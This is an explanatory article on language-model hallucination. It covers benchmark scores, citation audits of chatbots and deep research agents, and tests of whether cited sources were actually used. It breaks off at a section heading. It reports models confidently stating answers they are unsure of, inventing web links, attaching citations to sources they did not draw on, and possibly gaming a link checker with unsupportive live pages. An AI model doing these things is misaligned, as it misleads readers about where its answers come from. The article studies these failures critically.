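# Source tracing and stated uncertainty as ways to reduce hallucination in language models

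## What hallucination is and why transparency is proposed as a remedy

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting how a text is likely to continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, and people use them to look up facts, summarise documents and draft reports. Some of what they write is false but reads as fluently as the rest. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations. One proposed remedy is transparency, which means giving the reader information about where an answer came from or how likely it is to be wrong.

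### How a language model produces an answer

Software splits the user's question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a neural network with billions of numerical settings, called weights. From the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness that favours likelier tokens, appends it to the text, and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer y₁ … yₙ to a question x is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it: P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁).

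Suppose someone asks when a minor bridge opened, and the network gives 1931 a probability of 0.4, 1932 a probability of 0.3, and spreads the rest over other years. The software picks a year and continues the sentence, and no step in the loop checks the sentence against the facts. The sentence reads equally well with any of these years, and a second attempt may produce a different one. Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, list this variability among the things that make language models hard for people to understand.

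The facts in a language model's answer come from its weights unless someone supplies them. Training adjusts the weights so that the model predicts an enormous body of text as well as possible, and facts that recur in that text affect the weights. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone. Nobody can read through this knowledge and check it entry by entry, and the weights don't record which document a fact came from.

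Language models have particular trouble with rare facts. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked several models 350 short questions about artworks and research papers, some real but obscure and others made up by the researchers. The models tended to decline the questions about made-up items and to give false answers about the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that an invented title leaves no trace in the weights, while an obscure real one leaves just enough to prompt a guess. This would fit the bridge example, where a weak trace makes several years somewhat likely and the model still has to pick one.

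Many products now add a search step through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents that seem relevant and adds them to the input before the model answers. The model still generates text through the same loop, but the probabilities now depend on the fetched text as well as the weights. It can therefore still misreport a document or fill a gap in it from parametric knowledge.

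### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is false or unsupported content that a model presents as fact. Testing for false content means comparing the answer with the world. For example, a model might give 1932 as the opening year of a bridge that opened in 1931. Testing for unsupported content means comparing the answer with a supplied source. For example, a contract might set a notice period of 30 days when the model's summary has 60. An answer can pass one test and fail the other. If the contract misstates the law, a faithful summary repeats the mistake, and a summary that corrects it without noting the change is true about the law but unfaithful to the contract.

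Models that are good at recalling facts from their weights can be bad at staying faithful to a supplied document, and vice versa. *The FACTS Leaderboard*, by Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues at Google (2025), tested the two abilities separately. On recall, OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6%. On faithfulness, Claude scored 62.1% and o3 scored 36.2%. Both models are now old, but gaps of about 26 points in opposite directions make it hard to treat hallucination as a single defect that a model has more or less of.

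Researchers differ on which errors count as hallucinations. Fan and colleagues exclude errors caused by outdated training text, searches that return the wrong documents, or faulty reasoning. By their definition, a model that repeats a widely printed mistake has not hallucinated, even though anyone who believes the answer is as misinformed as if it had.

Researchers also disagree about whether a hedged error counts as a hallucination. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) propose reserving the word for confident errors, because an error with an honest hedge is only a hypothesis for the reader to consider. On their view, a model that wrongly dates the bridge with "possibly 1932, but I am not certain" has made an error but has not hallucinated. Most scoring schemes do not account for the hedge. Confident errors are common enough to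 worry developers. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which its model Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

### How often leading models hallucinate

No single rate exists, because the result depends on the questions, and the makers of benchmarks choose hard ones. For answers without search, a useful series begins with Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and they put 6,000 short questions from law, health, software and other professional fields to models that had no tools. The instructions told each model to answer only if confident. With c correct answers, p partly correct, i incorrect and a abstentions, the main score is

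100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a),

so a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, and declining costs nothing.

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only two others scored above zero. The current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy, and Claude Fable 5.2 still scores 67, answering 79% of the questions correctly. This is a very large gain in a year, but the difference between those two numbers means that the model still answers about 12% of these difficult questions wrongly, even though it was instructed to decline when unsure.

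The same leaderboard's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is i / (p + i + a), the wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not get right. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4%. Claude Fable 5.2's rate works out at more than half, because out of every hundred questions it fails to answer 21 correctly and gives a wrong answer to about 12 of those. Gemini 4 Argon therefore gives at most 4 wrong answers per hundred questions, but it also gives fewer right ones. A model with very little knowledge can do well on this measure by declining to answer, which is presumably how the small LFM3-1.7B comes third with 8%. Conversely, Anthropic reports that on questions without search Claude Mythos 5.1 declines less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers, for a slightly lower net score.

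The benefit of search is harder to measure. Cheng and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on recall and 83.8% with a search tool, but the gap doesn't measure the benefit because the two tests use different questions, and they chose the search questions to be hard for a model without search. Fan and colleagues tested the same models on the same material with and without search. Their benchmark consists of three-turn conversations about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Outside programming, the models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and an automated judge looked up the source and read it. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 60.0% of cases without search and 30.2% with it; for GPT-5.2-thinking the figures were 53.8% and 38.2%.

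Those percentages are high partly because a claim counted as a hallucination if its citation was wrong or the source did not support it, even if the claim was true. The questions also leaned towards niche material. On SimpleQA, an older set of short factual questions, GPT-5-thinking with search gets 95.1% right. The comparison dates from February 2026, and newer models have replaced the ones in it, so I expect the rates to have fallen since. The direction of the effect is more likely to hold, although it was not consistent even then. On legal cases, GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse with search (35.6%) than without (33.5%).

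Developers' own reports suggest that models hallucinate less than they used to, but don't establish how often they still do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged for containing mistakes. OpenAI warns that error rates on such a sample are far higher than in ordinary use.

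### Source tracing and stated uncertainty

If errors will persist for some time, readers need a way to tell which answers to doubt, and they can't judge this from how fluent the prose is. Source tracing means showing where a statement comes from. In a chatbot with search, this is usually a link after a sentence. Researchers also try to trace statements back to passages in the training text. Both methods give the reader something outside the model to compare the answer with.

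Exposing uncertainty means showing how likely an answer is to be wrong, by giving a percentage, using a phrase such as "I think", or declining to answer. This seems feasible because, in the bridge example, the network's output contained a sign of possible error, probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, that was left out of the finished sentence. But passing such a signal on to the reader is not simple. Liao and Vaughan point out that a correct answer may have many equally good wordings, in which case the probability of any one wording is low even though the answer is correct.

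Both proposals are part of wider research on transparency. Liao and Vaughan, two Microsoft researchers, wrote a roadmap for this research. By transparency they mean enabling people to form an appropriate understanding of what a system can do, how it works and how to use its outputs. They sort existing methods into four approaches. Model reporting documents what the developer trained the model on, what it is for and where it falls short. Publishing evaluation results includes releasing scores like the ones above. Explanations describe how a system arrived at its outputs, and communicating uncertainty gives some measure of how uncertain those outputs are.

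Documentation and benchmark scores describe a model in general. A reader who knows that Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 12% of hard questions wrong has reason to be careful, but can't tell from that figure whether a particular answer is wrong. Source tracing and stated uncertainty are meant to give information about that particular answer. Liao and Vaughan's roadmap treats uncertainty as a separate topic, while source tracing falls under explanations. They suggest that links to the search results behind an answer can serve as an explanation, and they list influential training examples among the older kinds.

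They say an explanation should at least be faithful to how the system works, understandable to the person who receives it, and useful for that person's purpose. A link to a source can fail to be faithful if, for example, the model wrote the sentence from its weights without using the linked page. They also warn that transparency can shift the burden of finding errors from the company that makes a system to the people who use it.

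### Trust, trustworthiness and three routes to less harm

Companies often present transparency as a way to build trust. Liao and Vaughan side with researchers who think this is the wrong aim, since more trust in an unreliable system does harm. Trust is a person's feeling towards a system, or behavior based on that feeling, while trustworthiness is how much trust the system's record merits. They endorse the goal of raising trust where a system is trustworthy and lowering it where it is not.

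Appropriate reliance is a stricter standard because it requires the reader to accept each right answer and reject each wrong one. Suppose a model is right four times out of five, and a reader who knows this accepts four out of five answers at random. The reader's overall trust matches the model's record, but the reader still accepts, on average, four fifths of the wrong answers.

Transparency could reduce the harm from hallucination in three ways. The model could make fewer errors, people could catch more of the errors it makes, or people could put less belief in wrong answers they cannot check. To illustrate the second, suppose a model gives a reader 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and the reader catches 8 of the errors by following the links and checking the sources. The reader is then misled by 12 answers instead of 20, although the model's error rate is still 20%.

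The reader can also end up believing 12 wrong answers in other ways. A search step might improve the answers so that only 12 are wrong in the first place, and the reader checks nothing. The improvement then comes from the documents in the model's input, and the links on the screen contribute nothing. Or the reader might be unable to check, but the model marks 30 answers as doubtful, including 8 of the wrong ones, and the reader sets all 30 aside. That also leaves 12 wrong answers believed, but the reader loses 22 right answers, whereas checking links takes time. A refusal to answer differs slightly from a hedge because it removes the wrong answer altogether and so lowers the number of errors made, though it also removes any right answers the model would have given.

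The routes can also work against each other. Liao and Vaughan cite experiments in which explanations made people more likely to follow an AI system's output when it was wrong, and other work in which the presence of an explanation raised trust regardless of its content. In one earlier study with collaborators, showing people the inner workings of even a simple statistical model made them worse at spotting its mistakes, apparently because of information overload. None of this research concerned links in a chatbot, but the same worry applies to them. Suppose a wary reader would believe only 10 of the same 20 wrong answers if they came without links. With links, the reader catches 8 errors but believes the other 12 answers because each has a source beneath it. A study that counted only the errors caught would record a gain of 8, even though the reader now believes 2 more false answers.

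## How models cite retrieved sources and how often the citations hold up

When a chatbot puts a link after a sentence, a reader will reasonably assume that the linked page supports the sentence. If it does, the citation is correct. Recent audits found that most links work, but that many working links lead to pages that do not support the sentence. The share is hard to estimate because the auditors used different rules and got very different results.

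### What counts as support

To measure support, researchers need a test that different people will apply in the same way. The standard one is Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). A statement s passes against a source P if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s". In their example, a Wikipedia paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and dates his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, to November 1968. The claim that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes because a reader can work out his age from the dates, even though the paragraph does not state it.

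Raters can check only a complete statement against a source. A chatbot in mid-conversation may write only "he was 25 years old", so raters use the earlier turns to work out who "he" is and which moment the sentence refers to. Rashkin and colleagues had raters do this before they saw the source, because people who can already see the source tend to be forgiving about vague sentences. Raters went on to decide whether the source supported the whole answer only if the answer made sense on its own. An answer failed if it included even one unsupported detail, used misleading wording, left out important context, or slightly changed what was in the source.

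Some cases are hard to judge even under strict rules. Suppose a source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a model writes that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The rater has to add the times and know that these three films make up the trilogy. Five people rated each example in the study, and the majority decided.

### Three ways to produce a citation

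In the most common design, software retrieves documents first and the model cites them as it writes. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called ALCE around this design in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. The software splits Wikipedia, or a large sample of the web, into 100-word passages and puts the five that best match the question, numbered, into the model's input. An instruction and two worked examples show the model how to end each sentence with the numbers of the passages that support it. The model generates these numbers the same way it generates words, by picking a likely next token, and no step checks that the cited passages support the sentence.

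Deep research agents extend this design by searching the web over many steps and writing long reports. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent sends a query to a search engine and gets back titles, addresses and short extracts. The agent then opens some of the pages and either searches again or stops and writes the report from everything it has collected.

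Other systems answer first and look for support afterwards. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) starts from a finished text by any model and prompts a language model to write search queries that cover the text's claims. For each query, the software fetches five web pages and keeps the best-matching four-sentence extract. The language model then compares the text with the extract and, if they disagree, changes the text as little as possible to match. The reader gets the revised text with up to five extracts as evidence.

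One worked example in RARR's prompts corrects a text that includes the claim that people's breathing switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes during sleep. The retrieved extract gives an average of two hours, from a small 2016 study, and the correction changes only the number. A strict AIS rater would probably still fail the corrected text, because the extract does not mention sleep and the text omits that the figure comes from one small study.

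Developers can also train a model to quote. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, did this at DeepMind with a system called GopherCite. It writes an answer, then the title of a document, then a quotation from that document. During the quotation, software blocks any token that would depart from the document's text, so the quotation is always verbatim. It can still be beside the point, and the training is meant to prevent that:

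1. The researchers prompted an existing model for tens of thousands of answers with quotations. Paid raters marked whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it.
2. The researchers trained the model on about 5,000 answers that passed.
3. Raters compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used about 33,000 comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer.
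4. Through reinforcement learning, they adjusted the first model towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

The reward model is also useful after training, when it can pick the best of many candidate answers. On 115 factual questions, raters found 50% of answers plausible and supported when the system showed its first attempt, and 80% when it showed the highest-scoring of 64, close to the 84% for answers and evidence prepared by people. Both of the system's results came from a model that had been through only the first two steps of training, so the gain came from selection. On 121 questions that called for an explanation, the best version reached 67%. GopherCite writes its quotation after its answer, so even a good quotation doesn't show whether the document led the model to the answer.

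### Citation recall and citation precision

ALCE scores citations on recall and precision. Recall is the share of sentences that are fully supported by the passages they cite. Precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support.

To compute these measures for a sentence s that cites a set of passages C, let φ(passages, s) be 1 if the passages imply s and 0 if they do not. A language model trained to judge whether one text implies another supplies the value.

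- The sentence has recall 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1, with all the passages in C read together as one text. Otherwise it has recall 0.
- A citation c in C is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1. In words, c does not support the sentence alone, and the other passages support it without c.
- A citation has precision 1 if its sentence has recall 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise it has precision 0.

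The answer's citation recall is the average score of its sentences, and its citation precision is the average score of its citations. Here is an invented answer about the bridge from the previous section, with the scores it would get.

| Sentence | Cited passages | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | A gives the date | 1 | A: 1 |
| It cost £2 million and took three years to build. | B gives the cost, C the building time, D the history of the river | 1 | B: 1, C: 1, D: 0 |
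| It was the longest in the country. | E has it as "one of the longest" | 0 | E: 0 |
| Engineers strengthened it in 1960. | none | 0 | – |

Two of the four sentences pass, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations pass, so precision is 60%. Citing a second passage with the opening date would not have lowered precision, because that passage would support the sentence by itself. Gao, Yen and colleagues allowed this kind of redundancy because people often cite several sources for an important claim.

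The weakness of φ is that it has no score for partial support. Suppose the second sentence had cited B and another passage that gave both the cost and the building time. ALCE would count B as irrelevant, while a person would probably say it partially supports the sentence. The automatic scores agreed with human judgements on 85% of recall decisions and 78% of precision decisions.

On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the 2023 version of ChatGPT had a citation recall of 73.6% when it received the passages first. When it answered from its weights and software then attached the closest passage to each sentence, recall was 26.7%. Many sentences were correct but did not resemble any retrieved passage closely enough for the software to match them. Good citations and good answers did not always go together. On "how" and "why" questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, ChatGPT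 covered more of the expected points without passages (18.6%) than with them (12.0%), because irrelevant passages interfered with its answers.

Picking the best of several attempts helped here too, although the automatic score exaggerated the gain. Gao, Yen and colleagues generated four answers per question and kept the one with the highest citation recall. On the answers that people also rated, the automatic score rose from 75.3% to 83.9%, while the human score rose from 74.7% to 79.3%. Roughly half of the automatic gain came from selecting answers that the automatic judge scored too highly.

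A later comparison favoured adding citations after the text is written over citing while writing. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) tested four methods of each kind on four datasets. Human raters found that the evidence backed every claim in 78% of outputs with citations added afterwards, against 69% for citing while writing. Citations that were invented or came from outside the reference collection appeared in 37% and 41% of outputs, respectively.

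The conflict with ALCE is smaller than it appears. ALCE's answer-first method attached a passage without verifying it, while one of the methods in the newer comparison also verifies its citations. On one of the four datasets, the answer-first methods only had to find a source for a finished claim, while the others also had to write the claim. Nearly all the methods ran on one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, so the 9-point gap may not hold for large models. Saxena and colleagues found that retrieval itself had a much larger effect. On a fact-checking dataset, giving the cite-while-writing method retrieved documents raised its citation score from 27% to 77%.

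### Links that lead nowhere

The models tested in ALCE cited passages from a fixed collection. Commercial chatbots cite the open web, and a model can generate a web address token by token, as it does any other text, so the address may look right but not lead to a real page.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured how often ten systems cited hallucinated links in their answers to the same 100 research tasks. They requested each cited page and, if it did not load, looked it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed the link as stale if the archive had a copy, meaning that the page once existed, and as hallucinated if the archive had none.

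Between 5% and 18% of links did not load, and between 3% and 13% had no archived copy and so had probably never existed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rates of both. OpenAI's deep research agent had a fairly high share of dead links (10.1%), but most were stale, meaning the page had once existed, and only 3.5% of its links were hallucinated. Four of OpenAI's ordinary models with search had no stale links, so all their dead links were apparently made up. Rao and colleagues suspect that these models wrote some addresses without drawing on search results, but they could not inspect the products to check.

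They describe their figures as lower bounds, though one source of error could make them too high. The Wayback Machine does not hold every page, so a real page that vanished before the archive saved it would count as hallucinated.

A second test used 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields and three generally newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate of dead links (4.2%), followed by GPT-5.1 (8.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (9.4%). Claude's rate varied widely by subject: it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

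Dead links are easy to detect, and the researchers wrote a short program to do so. They gave it as a tool to the same three models on 435 of the expert questions. The program takes an address from the model and reports whether the page loads and, if not, whether an archived copy exists. The model can then replace the link and check again. The share of confirmed dead links in the final answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude.

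The real figures are probably one or two percentage points higher. The program could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because a site blocked automated visits. When the researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, 11% were dead. The fix depends on a competent model. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead.

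A model could also pass the check by replacing a dead link with a live page that does not support the claim, and someone would have to read the page to find out.

### Working links that do not support the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports on 130 research questions. One program split each report into sentences and matched them with their links, and another fetched the linked pages. A language model then judged whether each page was on the same topic as the sentence citing it and whether it supported the facts in that sentence. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions about support by hand and then adjusted how it made them.

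For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic. The judge found that the pages supported the sentences citing them much less often, in 77% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model, and 39% for GPT-5 Mini, the worst of the 11. A reader who only checked that the link opened and glanced at the headline would find little wrong with most of these citations.

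Yu and colleagues went through the logs of deep research agents step by step and classified the errors. Their findings suggest how a sentence can end up beside a real and relevant link that does not contain its facts. When an agent had not found enough evidence for a required section, it sometimes filled the gap from parametric knowledge. When sources disagreed, it sometimes went with the one it had found early or that ranked high, and left the conflict out of the report. Agents looking up specific facts often relied on the short extracts in the search results without opening the page.

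Onweller and colleagues tested whether more searching improves citations by capping the number of tool calls (searches and page visits) at seven different levels. The table shows how often the cited page supported the sentence at each cap.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
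| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell for both models, and far more for GPT-5.4, while more than 92% of links worked and stayed on topic at every level. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model with more pages in its input is less able to track which page each fact came from.

That may be right, but the scoring could also produce some of the decline. The judge compared each sentence with one page at a time. If a sentence combines a cost from one page with a date from another and cites both, neither page supports the whole sentence, so both citations fail. The sentence would pass under ALCE, which checks it against all the cited passages together. A model that has visited more pages has more opportunities to write such sentences. The paper also does not state how many questions or citations each percentage is based on, so a change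 such as GPT-5.4's fall from 37% to 17% between the last two levels may be partly due to chance. A steady decline in two models from different companies is harder to dismiss, and it is reason enough not to treat a long list of sources as a sign of reliability.

An earlier audit, *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), used 303 questions to test nine search and deep research products as the public uses them. Just over half were debate questions with a built-in slant, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels, and experts in various fields supplied the rest. A language model compared every statement in an answer with every source the product had listed, whether or not the statement cited it. Citation accuracy was the share of citations whose source supported the statement.

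The researchers give a range of 40% to 80% for deep research products. GPT-5's deep research mode scored 79.1% and Perplexity's scored 58.0%. The low end of the range is uncertain because the paper gives Gemini's score as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another. GPT-5 with ordinary web search scored lower than all of them, at 31.4%.

The judge had checked all the listed sources, so the audit could also identify supporting sources that a product listed but failed to cite. GPT-5's deep research mode included 87.5% of the possible correct citations, and Perplexity's included 9.1%. A reader of the Perplexity report would have had to search the source list to find most of the support.

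### Why the audits disagree

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported much better results in *DeepResearch Bench*. They wrote 100 research tasks, which Rao and colleagues later reused, and found citation accuracy between 78% and 90% for four deep research agents and about 94% for two Claude models with search. Later papers quote the range as 78–94%, which leaves out two Perplexity models at 39% and 49%.

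The audits even rank the products differently. Perplexity's deep research agent came first among the four agents in DeepResearch Bench with 90%, but scored 58% in DeepTRACE. OpenAI's agent came last in DeepResearch Bench with 78%, but its GPT-5 successor came first in DeepTRACE with 79%. The products changed in the months between the two audits, and the questions were different, but some of the gap must come from how the researchers measured citation accuracy.

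Evaluators have to choose which sentences a link covers. For example, a three-sentence paragraph about the bridge might end with one link, to a page that supports only the last sentence. In DeepResearch Bench, a language model lists the statements that go with each link. If it lists only the last sentence, the citation is 100% accurate. Onweller and colleagues applied a link to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, so the same paragraph would score one out of three. Their rule fits the way people often cite, with one reference for several related sentences, but it also penalises a model for every sentence of background that the link was not meant to cover.

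Auditors also differ in how they treat pages they cannot read. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues could not retrieve about 15% of the pages and left them out. Excluding such pages can make a product look more accurate than it is. In Rao and colleagues' check of the DeepResearch Bench reports, 13% of the links from Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had probably never existed. Du and colleagues give that agent a citation accuracy of 81%. If that figure covers only working links, the agent's accuracy over all links would be nearer 71%.

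A judge that receives only the beginning of a long report will miss any support that appears later. Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters, perhaps 800 words, when checking whether it was on topic, but they do not state whether they did the same when checking whether it supported the claim. If they did, some of the claims they count as unsupported may have had support further down the page. They also counted a claim as unsupported whenever the judge was uncertain.

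All these audits use a language model as judge, and such judges make mistakes. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared their judge with people on 100 cases and found a correlation of 0.62, which they call moderate agreement. Suppose 90% of citations truly support their claims and the judge is right 85% of the time, both when a citation holds up and when it doesn't. The judge will pass 76.5% of citations correctly and another 1.5% by mistake, so the measured rate will be 78%. Random errors like these move scores towards 50%, so they could explain why a good system gets 78% but not why GPT-5.4 falls as low as 17%, although a judge that is consistently too strict could produce a very low score.

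The percentages are therefore of little use for judging a product without the rules behind them. Comparisons within one audit are safer because every model is scored by the same rules. These comparisons give no reason to assume that newer models cite better. In Onweller and colleagues' results, GPT-5.4 scored 48% on support against 59% for the older GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54% against 77% for Opus 4.5. The newest models in any of these audits date from early 2026, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Even Yu and colleagues' October 2026 paper used deep research agents that ran on GPT-5 and Step-3.5-Flash.

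### When the source itself is wrong

A citation can pass every test above and still mislead, because a page can support a false claim. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth out of AIS and suggested measuring the quality of sources separately. A system like RARR edits the text to agree with whatever page it finds, so if the text was right and the page is wrong, it can add an error along with a citation that supports it.

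Menick and colleagues compared how often GopherCite's answers were supported with how often they were true, using questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to draw out common misconceptions. Raters who saw the answers with their quotations judged 59.3% plausible and supported. In a separate rating, people saw the same answers without the quotations, next to lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged only 22.2% truthful and informative, barely more than the 21.2% for the original model without citations.

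When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. These answers show a bias that could also affect less unusual questions. Hardly anyone publishes a page explaining that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model that must quote a source has none for the true answer. This problem did not arise when GopherCite was asked how much of the brain people use, because many articles debunk the myth that it is only 10%.

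Some true statements can't be supported by a short quotation. To support the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher, for example, a model would have to go through every president's occupation. A model can also quote selectively, for instance by accurately citing a study that several later studies failed to replicate. Menick and colleagues decided against restricting the system to a list of trusted sites because no list would cover every topic and even Wikipedia contains errors.

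## Whether the model used the source it cites

A citation can pass every check in the previous section even if the model never used the source. Those checks compare the sentence with the cited page, so the result is the same whether the model took the fact from that page or already had it in its weights.

### Correct but unfaithful citations

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call the citation of a document for a statement faithful if it meets three conditions:

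- The document is one of those that the software retrieved and put into the model's input.
- The document supports the statement, which is what makes a citation correct.
- The document causally affected the statement.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of someone asking for the capital of Germany. Document 1 states that the capital is Berlin, and document 2 is about Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes the answer from document 1 and cites it, the citation is faithful. But because the question is easy, the model may instead produce "Berlin" from its weights and then cite document 1 because the document agrees. That citation is correct but unfaithful, and the reader sees the same text in both cases. A model that picks citations this way might also cite document 2, which contains the word "Berlin" but does not support the answer. The researchers call it post-rationalization when a model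 answers first and then attaches a source that looks suitable.

Systems that look for sources only after writing the answer always fail the third condition, unless they then revise the answer, as RARR does. A model that writes its citations along with the answer may or may not meet it.

The finished text can't show whether a model used the document it cites, so researchers change the input and check how the output responds. If the model did use the document, altering the relevant fact in it should lead the model to change its statement or draw on something else. Adding irrelevant material elsewhere should not move the citation.

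### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues tested whether irrelevant material affects a model's citations. They gave questions answerable from Wikipedia to Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that the company Cohere trained to give cited answers.

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words of a cited statement, such as "Emperor penguin", and append them to a passage that the model did not cite for that statement.
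3. The model answers the same question again with the altered passage in its input.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered passage for the statement.

The planted words have no context, so they are not a good reason to cite the passage. The model still cited it in 57% of cases when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, and in 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. When the researchers added an unrelated passage containing the planted words, the model cited it in 12% of cases. The study's headline figure, "up to 57%", is the highest of these three rates.

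In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still in its input.

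They also added a control. A model might cite the altered passage even without the planted words, so they ran the same input without those words and subtracted:

rate due to planting = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted).

The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. On one dataset, the model cited such a passage somewhere in its answer in all 69 cases without planting, because the researchers had picked passages that it already cited, and in 58 of 69 after planting. Without the control, those 58 cases would look like widespread post-rationalization. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the claim in question, planting raised the number of cases from 0 to 9 of 69.

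For relevant but uncited passages the control rate is zero by construction. Taking the planted words out restores the original input, and with the randomness switched off the model repeats its original answer. These are the rates for that version of the test:

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
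| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The last three columns show search agents that other groups trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, mainly with a reward for correct final answers. None improved, and the only statistically clear change was a 3-point drop for R-Search on RAGTruth. The study could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, so a small improvement is possible. The agents also had to work from five fixed passages, although they were trained to search. Still, this result is expected, because the reward did not depend on which passage an agent cited.

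The control does not explain the drop from 57% to 14%, because it subtracts nothing in this version of the test. The two studies differ in other ways. Khan and Bhuyan allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered passage could be cited only in place of the original source, while Command R+ could cite several documents for one statement and add the altered one to the list. Wallat and colleagues counted only the reruns in which the original statement reappeared, which was 63% to 70% of them. Over all reruns, their 57% would be at most about 40%. The studies also used different models and different rules for choosing the planted words.

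Neither rate measures the share of answers that came from memory. In the Batman case, the model may well have read the answer in the Ledger article and then cited the wrong passage. The altered plot summary does not support the claim, because the planted phrase breaks off before naming the role, so the new citation is incorrect as well as unfaithful. The test shows that a few matching words can lead the model to cite a passage, which casts doubt on its correct citations too, because it may have chosen them the same way. Khan and Bhuyan mention a more charitable explanation, that the model is following the instruction to answer from the passages and the altered passage now contains the words. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits.

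Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found signs of word matching inside another small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it for the capital of Uganda, once with a document that gave the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to start a citation. An early signal that the name in the question, "Uganda", had also appeared in the document had a large effect. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among those with the largest effect. This suggests that the process that triggers a citation can run alongside the one that produces the answer without depending much on it. But they did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they could not measure how far the two processes overlap.

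### Changing the fact in the source

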